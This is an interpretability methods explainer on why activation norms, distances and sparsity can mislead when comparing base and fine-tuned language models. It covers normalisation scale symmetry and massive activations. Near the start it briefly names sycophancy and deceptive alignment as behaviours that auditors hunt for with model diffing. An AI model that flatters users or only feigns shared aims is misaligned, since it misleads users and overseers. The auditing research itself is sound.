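# Pitfalls of reading activation magnitudes as evidence of what fine-tuning changed

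## What is compared, and the five premises behind the comparison

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, to improve its medicine or mathematics, or to make it refuse harmful requests. The training changes the model's weights, and with them its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers often run some text through the fine-tuned model and the model it started from (here called the base model, even if it has already had instruction training). They compare how large the activations are, how far apart they are, or how many are near zero. They usually conclude that the model learned something where these measurements differ most.

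*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) uses "model diffing" to mean the study of what changes inside a model during fine-tuning. It gives two reasons for studying these changes. The first is practical, since fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training and its effects should therefore be easier to understand than the whole model. The second is safety, because many worrying behaviors emerge during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deceptive alignment (only appearing to share the developers' aims). An auditor looking for such a behavior needs to know whether the layer with the largest activation magnitude is the right place to look.

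### The vectors inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which works on the token's own vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this vector as a residual stream. No block replaces it; each block adds its output to it. After the last layer the stream is therefore a running sum:

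final vector = token's starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

One more matrix turns that sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

The norm of a vector x with d entries is its Euclidean length, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²). Because the blocks keep adding, norms tend to grow with depth. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found this growth, along with a wide spread from token to token. The blocks see little of it, because current models rescale the vector before each block. The Llama models do so with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*:

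RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The gᵢ are learned gains, one for each coordinate. Before the model multiplies by these gains, every normalized vector has length √d. Scaling x by a positive factor α scales RMS(x) by the same factor, so α cancels and the output doesn't change. LayerNorm, the older operation, subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling in much the same way, so α cancels there too.

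Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Directions matter because much current work assumes that they carry concepts. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. As *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a medical image-and-text model, describes it, high-level features correspond roughly to straight lines in activation space. A block "reads" a direction when it takes the dot product of its input with that direction. Models also appear to hold more features than they have coordinates, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and a single coordinate contributes to many of them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and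 Random Transformers* (2025) explains that superposition can work because only a few concepts are active on any one token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. In the standard form, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns an activation h into z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where f is a simple non-linear function and z has far more entries than h. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. (A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once.)

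### The usual procedure

Let b be the base model's activation and t the fine-tuned model's, for the same text, token and layer. The common statistics are the norms ‖b‖ and ‖t‖, the mean absolute activation (the average of |bᵢ| or |tᵢ| over coordinates), the norm of the difference ‖t − b‖, and some measure of sparsity (how few coordinates account for most of the vector's size). The researcher averages a statistic over tokens, plots it by layer or ranks individual units by it, and identifies the highest-scoring layers or units as what fine-tuning changed.

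Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, followed this procedure on a large scale. They ran the same benchmark texts through base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of the OLMo2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they computed the cosine similarity between the two versions, the distance between their average activations (the "mean shift"), and a sparsity score that counts entries smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the mean shift stayed below 1 for most of the depth, then rose past 12 in the last five layers. They concluded that the top layers are where new information overwrites old.

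*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed for an earlier generation of models that fine-tuning changes higher layers more than lower ones. Even in the higher layers, the correlation between the new and original representations stayed above 0.5.

Other researchers rank single neurons, the values inside an MLP block just after its non-linear step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training. They scored each neuron by the root mean square of its activation difference across all generated tokens and picked the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) lists the twelve neurons whose average activation changed most, some up and some down. The effects of silencing them one at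 a time varied from neuron to neuron.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports a small distance between the activation patterns of base and fine-tuned models and concludes that fine-tuning changed little. This inference needs the same support as inferring a large change from a large distance.

### Five premises

To get from "this number differs more here" to "this is what the model learned", a researcher has to assume that:

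1. The two models share a scale, so that a length of 10 means the same in both.
2. A few coordinates or tokens do not set the average.
3. The coordinates mean something, and each means the same thing in both models.
4. The difference comes from what the training taught, and the inputs or the training recipe did not produce it.
5. A larger difference has a larger effect on behaviour.

RMSNorm is the reason to doubt that the two models share a scale. Each block receives the residual stream only after normalisation, so an overall change in activation length can have almost no effect on the model's computation yet dominate a plot. Such a change also affects sparsity measured with a fixed cutoff, such as the 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues chose. If every activation grows by 10%, all entries between 0.0091 and 0.01 rise above the cutoff, and the model looks less sparse although no vector has changed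 direction. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, a study of how sparsity varies with task difficulty, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the share of a vector's squared length that sits in its largest k% of entries, which rescaling does not change. Scale also varies between layers of one model. Zhao and colleagues found the large mean shift in the last fifth of the layers, where the activations of both models become much larger anyway. Cosine similarity fell there as well, so scale does not explain the whole shift, but a shift of 12 in those layers is not directly comparable with a shift of 1 in the middle layers.

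The ratio that Jin and colleagues use does not support the second premise, because the largest entries determine it by construction. Some models produce massive activations, which are extreme values at fixed coordinates on very few tokens, and one of these can outweigh thousands of ordinary entries in a norm or a mean. Norms also vary between tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation cut this spread by a factor of 10 to 100, which gives an idea of how unequal the raw vectors are before averaging.

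Whether a coordinate has a meaning of its own depends on where in the model it is. The non-linear step in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, gives some reason to think individual neurons have their own meanings. No such step acts on the residual stream, so in theory its coordinates are arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* investigates why they are not arbitrary in practice and tentatively attributes this to the optimiser used in training. The premise also requires that meanings survive fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues state this as a condition of their method, and to meet it they chose a form of training that only multiplies neuron activations by learned factors. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so it lacks this safeguard.

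*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) shows how much the choice of coordinates can affect the apparent size of a change. The model's raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with their original values throughout training. When the same activations were passed through an SAE with about 262,000 latents, the similarity fell as low as 0.557 in layer 22. Part of that drop may come from the SAE, because a latent near its threshold can switch on or off after a very small change in the raw activations.

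The fourth premise covers two kinds of input, the more obvious being the text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports higher "activation intensity" after reinforcement learning, for instance a rise of about 13% for a Mistral model on the longest samples of competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that more internal pathways are engaged and carry stronger signals. Their metric is an average of absolute attribution scores, which multiply a block's output by the gradient of the loss. Each model processed its own solution, so the rise mixes how the models compute with what they wrote. It helps that Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, at similar length, but this does not fully separate the two. For this reason, Chen and colleagues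 ran both models on the same text.

The other kind of input is what a layer receives from the layers below. Since the residual stream is a running sum, the activation difference at any layer is the sum of the differences in all block outputs up to that point. A layer whose weights did not change can therefore show a large difference received from below, and its own output will shift too because its input has. This accumulation can explain part of a late-layer peak, but it is unlikely to explain all of it in the OLMo2 models, because the weights of the last layers also changed most when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned those models on a separate task.

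Zhao and colleagues repeated their comparison with different random seeds and found the differences statistically significant. This accounts for noise but not for the effect of the training recipe itself. The same recipe might have moved the last layers just as far on unrelated data, and testing that requires a control fine-tune.

The evidence for the last premise is mixed. The best result in its favour comes from Chen and colleagues, who copied the activations of their 20,000 top-scoring neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the model from before safety training. This recovered over 90% of the safety performance, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. So the large differences, at least as a group, did include the ones that mattered, but the experiment does not establish that a neuron with twice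 the score matters twice as much.

Results from Zhao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the late peak marks where learning happens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B reached 37.5% accuracy when they trained only a middle segment containing a fifth of its layers, and 28% when they trained all layers with the same method. In the smallest model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. However, the best layers to train are not necessarily the ones where learning happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

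Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, test the link between change and importance more directly. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured how far the attention patterns had moved and estimated how much the task depended on that layer's components. For the second measure, they used gradients to approximate the effect of replacing the signal along one connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt. The selected components preserved at least 90% of task performance, so the selection was reasonable. The layers that changed most were often not the layers the task relied on, and Li and colleagues describe the correlation as weak.

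Their importance scores measure something slightly different from what premise 5 concerns. A component can be vital to a task because it already did that job in the base model, in which case fine-tuning need not change it. To measure the effect of the difference itself, a researcher has to use activation patching to move activations from one model into the other. Dumas and colleagues ran this kind of experiment and saw hints that some of the difference between base and chat models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

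### Ten units of nothing and three that flip the answer

A small example with invented numbers separates two of the premises. A residual vector with 4,096 coordinates has length 100, and all RMSNorm gains are 1, so every normalised vector has length √4096 = 64.

Suppose fine-tuning makes the vector 10% longer in the same direction. The activation difference has length 10. RMS(x) also rises by 10%, the factor cancels, and the next block reads exactly the input it read before. (The block then adds its usual output to a longer vector, so its contribution counts for a little less further on, unless the outputs have grown by 10% as well.)

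Now suppose that a different fine-tune only adds a component of length 3 to the vector, perpendicular to the rest, along a direction that a later block reads. After normalisation, this component has length 3 × 64 / 100, or about 1.92. Suppose also that a neuron in that block reads this component and outputs the amount by which it exceeds 1. The neuron's output is 0 in the base model, where the component is 0, and 0.92 after fine-tuning. If "yes" led "no" by 1 logit in the base model, and each unit of the neuron's output reduces that lead by 2 logits, the lead becomes 1 − 1.84 = −0.84 and the model answers "no".

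| Measure | 10% longer | 3 units along a direction a block reads |
|---|---|---|
| Change in norm | 10 | 0.045 |
| Norm of the activation difference | 10 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.9996 |
| Norm of the difference once both vectors have length 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Change in what the block reads | none | 1.92 where there was 0 |

Ranking by the norm of the difference puts the harmless 10% change first, by more than three to one. That case breaks premise 1, because the difference of 10 is a change of units and disappears once both vectors are scaled to the same length. The other case breaks premise 5, and rescaling does not fix that. A change of three units along a direction that no later block reads would produce the same first four figures in the table, but the answer would stay "yes".

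## Overall scale can grow or shrink without changing what the model does

The harmless 10% change in the last example affected a single vector. If fine-tuning instead made every token's starting vector and every block's output 10% larger, the two models would differ only in the size of their activations. Premise 1, that the models share a scale, would then be false.

### How the factor cancels

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, derive this symmetry because they want to merge separately trained models by averaging their weights, which goes wrong when two models express similar computations in different coordinates. The derivation covers pre-norm models, which normalise the stream before each block reads it. Let xₖ be the residual vector that reaches block k, and Fₖ everything the block does after normalising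 it. Then

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Fₖ(RMSNorm(xₖ))

Suppose we multiply the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector, by a positive number c. We do the same to the last matrix of each attention and MLP block, which writes to the residual stream, and to any biases added there. We leave all other weights unchanged.

1. Each token's starting vector is now c·x₀.
2. If the vector reaching a block is c·xₖ, RMSNorm removes the c. The block computes what it always did until its last matrix, which now outputs c·Fₖ(RMSNorm(xₖ)).
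3. The new stream is c·xₖ + c·Fₖ(RMSNorm(xₖ)), which equals c·xₖ₊₁.

The same step repeats in every layer, so every residual vector is c times as long. A final RMSNorm removes the factor before the output matrix computes the logits, so the logits are unchanged. The learned gains don't change this, because they act after the normalisation. LayerNorm gives the same result.

The cancellation is not exact, because models add a small constant, ε, to the mean squared entry before taking the root to avoid dividing by zero. For a vector of length 100 with 4,096 coordinates, the mean squared entry is about 2.44. An ε of 0.00001 then changes the RMS by two parts in a million, which is too little to matter here.

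If a model is compared with a copy scaled by c = 1.1, their activations differ by 0.1·xₖ at every layer. Since norms tend to grow with depth, a plot of this difference would rise towards the top layers and look like evidence that training had changed those layers most. The ratio of the two norms, ‖t‖ / ‖b‖, shows that the scaling is uniform, because it is 1.1 for every token at every layer.

### Where the cancellation fails

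Some models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. Multiplying this tied matrix by c makes the logits c times larger, because the final norm removes the factor that arrives through the residual stream, but the matrix is applied again after the norm. With c = 1.1, a lead of 2 logits becomes 2.2. In a choice between two tokens, the same token stays ahead, but its probability rises from 88% to 90%. Dividing the final norm's gains by c would restore the original logits.

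Gemma 2 normalises each block's output as well as its input, so the second norm removes any factor applied to the block's last matrix. An enlarged embedding would then outweigh everything the blocks add to it. For the symmetry to hold, the factor has to go into the gains of the second norm. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that developers typically exempt such gains from weight decay, the small shrinkage that training applies to most weights at every step, so little stops them from growing. The chat version of Gemma 2 does have larger activations than its base. Older models such as BERT normalise the stream itself after each addition. This keeps its length bounded, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes, so a common factor cannot build up.

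The most important exception for model comparisons is a change of scale in only one part of the network. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the next block adds a perpendicular vector of length 20, which turns the stream by 11.3 degrees. If the stream is twice as long and the block's output stays the same, the stream turns by only 5.7 degrees. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses in a proof the fact that a pre-norm block's output cannot exceed a fixed bound, however long the incoming vector is. Lengthening only a token's embedding therefore makes the contributions of later layers smaller relative to the stream.

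According to *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a model could compensate for a factor that varies with depth only if each layer had an extra multiplier on the skip path, the route that carries the old stream past the block. An ordinary pre-norm model has no such multiplier. So if the ratio ‖t‖ / ‖b‖ is constant across layers, the difference may be only a change of units. If the ratio varies with depth, the balance between early and late contributions has probably shifted, which changes the computation, whether or not it affects behaviour.

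### Growth over depth and growth over training

Norms grow in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is growth from layer to layer within a single forward pass. In GPT2-XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of about 8.3 (1.045⁴⁸) over all 48 layers. The rate is steady only from about layer 5 to layer 41, and the norm grows by a factor of about 4.9 over those layers.

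Simple geometry explains some of this growth. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) consider L independent layer outputs, each of length 1. Their sum has an expected squared length of L, so it is typically about √L long. This growth slows with depth, and going from 24 outputs to 48 makes the sum only 41% longer. For the sum to keep growing by a constant percentage, the outputs themselves must get longer. Franke and colleagues also expect longer outputs in late layers, because a late layer needs an output of about √L to have much effect on the stream. They think the gains in each block's input norm probably supply the extra length. This fits a finding in *LayerRoPE* (2026) that, across 16 language models, about 99% of the coordinates of these gains follow a shared trajectory from layer to layer.

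Norms start at different sizes and grow at different rates depending on the model. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the mean norm at five layers in three models. The norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama from the first of these layers to the last. At each layer, the GPT-J and Pythia norms were between 4.8 and 20.1 times those of Llama, so raw norms are not comparable across such families. The problem is milder when comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, because both start from the same weights.

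The other sense is growth over training, where one layer's activations get larger with more steps. The early evidence concerned weights. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The norm of the parameters grew with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps doubled it, while their direction changed less and less between checkpoints. Unlike the symmetry above, this growth can change what the model does even when direction stays fixed, because the parameters include the matrices that produce attention scores, and enlarging those makes attention sharper. Merrill and colleagues proved that if all parameters keep growing at the same rate, the model approaches a "saturated" network, in which each attention head looks only at its top-scoring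 positions.

In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) observed the overall scale drifting during training. Ordinarily, random noise in the gradients expands the weight matrices and weight decay shrinks them, and these effects balance at a norm proportional to √(learning rate / weight decay). Velikanov and colleagues suspected that this balance stopped models from learning the best scale, so they attached trainable multipliers to the matrices, without weight decay on the multipliers. The block outputs then grew throughout training. They attribute the growth to the normalisation, which leaves the final output the same if all contributions to the residual stream grow together. The growth would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but in the low-precision arithmetic used for training it led to very large activations and eventually to failed runs. A weight decay of 0.002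 on the multipliers stopped the growth.

Ordinary models do not necessarily drift in the same way. Velikanov and colleagues say that without the multipliers, the balance between noise and weight decay essentially fixes the scale. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) also found that weight decay stops overall activation size from rising. At each fine-tuning step, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the weights shrink by one part in a million per step, or 0.3% over 3,000 steps. Weight decay alone is therefore unlikely to produce a 10% gap in a short run with settings like these. It could have a larger effect in longer post-training at higher learning rates.

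### Measurements before and after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence is indirect, because few studies publish the mean residual norm at each layer for both the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. These measurements would be useful for each of the common methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning.

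In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and recorded the largest absolute activation anywhere in each model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| 7 billion | 13,248 | 13,312 |
| 32 billion | 30,848 | 22,144 |

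The peaks in the late layers changed, while the high plateau in the middle layers barely did. Uniform rescaling would have changed both by the same factor, so it does not explain the drop in the largest model. However, these values are maxima, each set by one coordinate on one token, so the typical vector may have changed quite differently. Chen, Tian and colleagues also followed a model called Ling-mini through pretraining, where the peak rose by a factor of 1.34 between 5 and 20 trillion tokens.

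*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measures the final-layer activations of a reward model (a model that scores answers instead of writing them) built on Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful answers, their average length, or norm, was 146.4 before fine-tuning and 145.6 after a control fine-tune. Over the same fine-tune, the activations went from pointing in slightly different directions to being almost parallel, and the length of their average vector rose from 98.6% to 99.9% of their average length. A plot of norms would not show this change. The steady length may mean little, because if the activations were already normalised, training could hardly have changed it.

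*SAEs usually transfer* provides weaker evidence. It sets aside tokens with abnormally long vectors, using the same cutoff for the base and chat versions of each model: 50 for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, 300 for Gemma 2B and 200 for Mistral-7B. The shared cutoff worked well, so the vectors of ordinary tokens are probably of similar length in both versions.

Some fine-tuning methods change norms a lot. The method in *Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) trains a scalar that scales block outputs up or down. In a vision-language model, it cut norms by 5–10% in the first three layers and by 40–47% in the last eight. Few fine-tunes act on scale so directly, and because the cut was uneven, this one changed the balance between layers.

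*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports the percentage change in one model's residual stream across several stages of post-training, measured while the model carries digits in arithmetic. The step from SFT to DPO changed the stream far more than the step from DPO to the final model. A percentage alone doesn't show how much of the change was in length and how much was in direction. The ratio of norms at each layer would have helped separate the two and would have been easy to add.

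### Where size does matter

Scaling the whole stream by a common factor is harmless because the components keep their relative sizes. If those relative sizes change, the answer can change too. In the earlier example, a component of length 3 was enough to flip the answer when the rest of the stream had length 100. If the rest of the stream grows to 150 and the component stays at 3, the block receives 3 × 64 / 150 = 1.28 instead of 1.92. The neuron's output falls from 0.92 to 0.28, so "yes" keeps a lead of 0.44 logits and the answer no longer flips.

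Attention scores also depend on the size of the query and key vectors they are computed from. A softmax turns each head's scores into attention weights. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12%. Doubling both scores gives 98% and 2%, so the head nearly ignores the second token. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that uniformly scaling the singular values of the weight matrices (how much each matrix stretches its input along its main directions) is equivalent to changing the attention temperature in this way.

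Some of the size of activations inside attention heads and MLPs is arbitrary. A head whose queries are twice as long and whose keys are half as long computes the same scores, so comparing query norms alone can't show whether the head's behavior changed. Li and Shen describe a similar freedom in the gated MLPs of current models, where each neuron multiplies a gate by a value. Doubling the value and halving the neuron's output weights leaves the block's output unchanged. This affects any ranking of neurons by how much their activations changed. Suppose neuron A changes by 0.1 and has output weights of length 5, while neuron B changes by 0.5 and has output weights of length 0.5. B ranks higher, but A changes the residual stream by 0.5 and B by only 0.25. Multiplying each neuron's change by the length of its output weights corrects the ranking.

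Scale also affects further training. If the stream is c times as long, a change to it must also be c times as large to have the same effect on the loss, so the gradient is c times smaller. McClendon and colleagues tested this by silencing large coordinates one at a time in a small model, and found that the size of the gradient multiplied by the vector's RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Two models with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), standard optimisers also follow different paths from two versions of a model that compute the same function with differently scaled weights inside a block.

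The "activation intensity" that Zhang and colleagues measured multiplies outputs by gradients. Rescaling the residual stream by c multiplies the outputs by c and the gradients by 1/c, so the score stays the same. The score rose after reinforcement learning, though not consistently after DPO, and a common factor in the stream cannot explain that rise.

Researchers are most likely to be misled by scale when steering a model. They add a chosen vector, multiplied by a coefficient, to the residual stream and observe how the behaviour changes. A coefficient of 8 makes a smaller relative change to a stream with norm 150 than to one with norm 100. Someone who applies the same coefficient to the original and fine-tuned models and sees less effect in the fine-tuned one might wrongly conclude that training made it resistant to steering. Setting the coefficient as a fraction of the stream's norm at the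 point where the vector is added avoids this mistake.

### Removing a common factor

Several corrections work, and each discards something.

| Correction | What it removes | What is lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each model's activations by one mean norm for the whole model | A common factor | Any real change in overall size |
| Divide by a separate mean norm at each layer | A factor that varies by layer | Shifts in the balance between layers |
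| Fit one factor c and study t − c·b | The best-fitting common factor | Any real change that lengthens all vectors alike |
| Scale every vector to length 1, or compare cosines | All differences in length | How much a later block can turn each vector |

The factor that best scales the base activations b to match the fine-tuned activations t is c = Σ(b·t) / Σ‖b‖², where the sums run over tokens and, for one shared factor, over layers. Li and Shen use the same least-squares formula to match the weights of two models. Suppose fine-tuning stretches a vector from length 100 to 110 and adds a perpendicular component of length 3. The raw difference has length 10.4. Scaling the base vector by c = 1.1 before subtracting leaves only the component of length 3, which is the part that can affect a later block.

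Dividing by a mean norm is fair only if most tokens have a norm close to the mean. A single divisor therefore works well for tokens in the same position but poorly for whole texts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the norms of the last token in 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. From the fourth layer onwards, their standard deviation was at most 8.5% of their mean in four models, and at most 14.6% when four more were included. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much wider variation after pooling all the tokens of a prompt, because typical norms differ between positions.

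Comparing directions avoids this problem, but cosine similarity makes large changes look small. The lowest value that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reported for raw activations was 0.96. If two vectors of length 100 have that similarity, one has a component of length 28 perpendicular to the other, more than nine times as long as the one that flipped the answer in the example.

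Normalisation can also erase a useful signal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) ran Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs of contrasting prompts from many datasets. Datasets where steering worked reliably tended to have larger activation differences between the two prompts. Dividing by each dataset's mean difference set every dataset's average to 1, which removed this pattern. All the activations came from one layer of one model, so there was no difference in overall scale to correct.

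In other cases, the result holds only after the correction. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) averaged activations over tokens to estimate each model's effective depth, and compared the estimate with a reference value. Gemma-3-12b was the only model above the reference. Scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging moved it below, with all the others. The discrepancy probably came from the first token of each text, whose norm spiked to 11 times the usual size at layer 7.

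## A few extreme coordinates and tokens dominate the averages

Scaling every activation vector to the same length, as in the corrected estimate for Gemma-3-12b, prevents tokens with long vectors from dominating an average. It does not prevent a large coordinate from dominating, because that coordinate still makes up the same share of its vector's length. Language models have both problems, so premise 2, that a few coordinates or tokens do not dominate the average, is often false for raw activations.

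### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an entry of the residual stream a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B the largest was 2,622 and the median 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 entries at one layer of this model, and at most four of them are massive. They occur at two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. If all the other entries of such a vector had the median size, their combined length would be about 13 (0.2 × √4095), and the entry of 2,622 would account for more than 99.99% of the vector's squared length.

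An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large on many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) count a coordinate as one if its values exceed 6.0 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of tokens. By this criterion, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which had massive activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) describe an extreme case in the last layer of XLNet, an older language model, where one coordinate averaged 180 and the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Dropping a few tokens from an average removes massive activations but not the effect of a coordinate like this one.

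A reported maximum depends heavily on which tokens the researchers sampled. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports a largest activation of only 30–40 for Llama-3-8B, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the same model. The results probably differ because Li and Subramani recorded activations only at chosen words. Llama tokenizers can place a special start marker before the first word. If one was added here, the sample left out that marker, which was the most extreme token.

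### The link to attention sinks

The weights that an attention head assigns to earlier tokens must add up to 1, even if none of those tokens is useful. The surplus usually goes to a token with little content, most often the first one, which every later token can see. Such a token is called an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations help to create sinks in pre-norm models:

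1. In one or two early layers, an MLP block strongly amplifies one direction of its input and writes huge values to a few coordinates. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, which pushes it towards the amplified direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary triggered the huge values when placed first.
2. The residual stream carries these values upwards. Later blocks add amounts to the same coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
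3. RMSNorm divides the vector by a root mean square that the huge values determine. All other coordinates shrink to almost nothing, and the normalised token looks nearly the same in every text.
4. Attention heads therefore compute nearly the same key for it every time. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than any other, and most of the attention goes there.
5. One or a few late blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the huge ones before the output.

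*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that about 95% of extreme activations fell on attention sinks, the tokens that draw extreme attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B's first token across texts from different tasks and found that, once the massive activation had appeared, the token's vector pointed in almost the same direction in all of them. The longest vector in a text in the middle layers therefore holds very little information about that text.

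The late cancellation could also make a small change look large. A late block that cancels a massive activation of 2,600 would leave a remainder of 26 in one coordinate if fine-tuning changed the values it writes by 1%. A plot of differences by layer might then peak near the top of the model.

### Reversing 999 signs out of 1,000

Take a vector with 1,000 coordinates, where the first entry is 1,000 and all the others are 1. Now reverse the sign of the other 999. The dot product of the two vectors is 1,000,000 − 999 = 999,001, and each has a squared length of 1,000,999. Their cosine similarity is

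999,001 / 1,000,999 ≈ 0.998

Without the first coordinate, the cosine similarity would be −1, the lowest possible value. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) states the general rule as a lemma that two vectors sharing one entry converge in direction as that entry grows. With a shared entry of 100 instead of 1,000, the similarity after the reversal is still 0.82.

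Euclidean distance has the same weakness. Raising the first entry from 1,000 to 1,100 moves the vector by 100, while reversing the signs of the other 999 entries moves it by 2 × √999, or about 63. A ranking by distance would therefore place a 10% change in one coordinate above the reversal of all the others.

The reversal could still affect the model's output. If all RMSNorm gains are 1, normalisation divides the vector by about 31.6, and the reversal changes the next block's input by a vector of length 2. In the earlier example, a component of length 1.92 was enough to flip the answer. Trained gains can give ordinary coordinates more weight than this. In a small model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the gain for the largest coordinate fell to 0.69, while the median gain in the same layer was about 1.25. Cosine similarity on the raw stream does not include this reweighting.

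*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a gap between the similarity of raw activations and that of SAE latents. A large coordinate shared by the base and fine-tuned models might explain part of this gap. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the activation difference, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. A few extreme tokens or coordinates could cause such concentration, but so could a real change along one direction. Repeating the calculation without the first token of each text would help distinguish these explanations.

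### One token in a hundred

A single extreme token can similarly distort an average over tokens. If 99 of 100 tokens have a norm of 10 and the remaining one has a norm of 3,000, the mean norm is 39.9, about four times the norm of nearly every token.

| | Mean norm | Median norm |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.9 | 10 |
| The extreme token becomes 20% shorter | 33.9 (−15%) | 10 (no change) |
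| The other 99 tokens become 20% longer | 41.9 (+5%) | 12 (+20%) |

The mean is four times the norm of a typical token. Changing the extreme token's norm by a given percentage moves the mean three times as much as changing all the other tokens' norms by the same percentage. The mean also depends on text length. With one extreme token per text, the mean norm is about 160 for a 20-token prompt and 13 for a 1,000-token document. A researcher who compares short chat prompts with long web pages could find a twelvefold difference within a single model.

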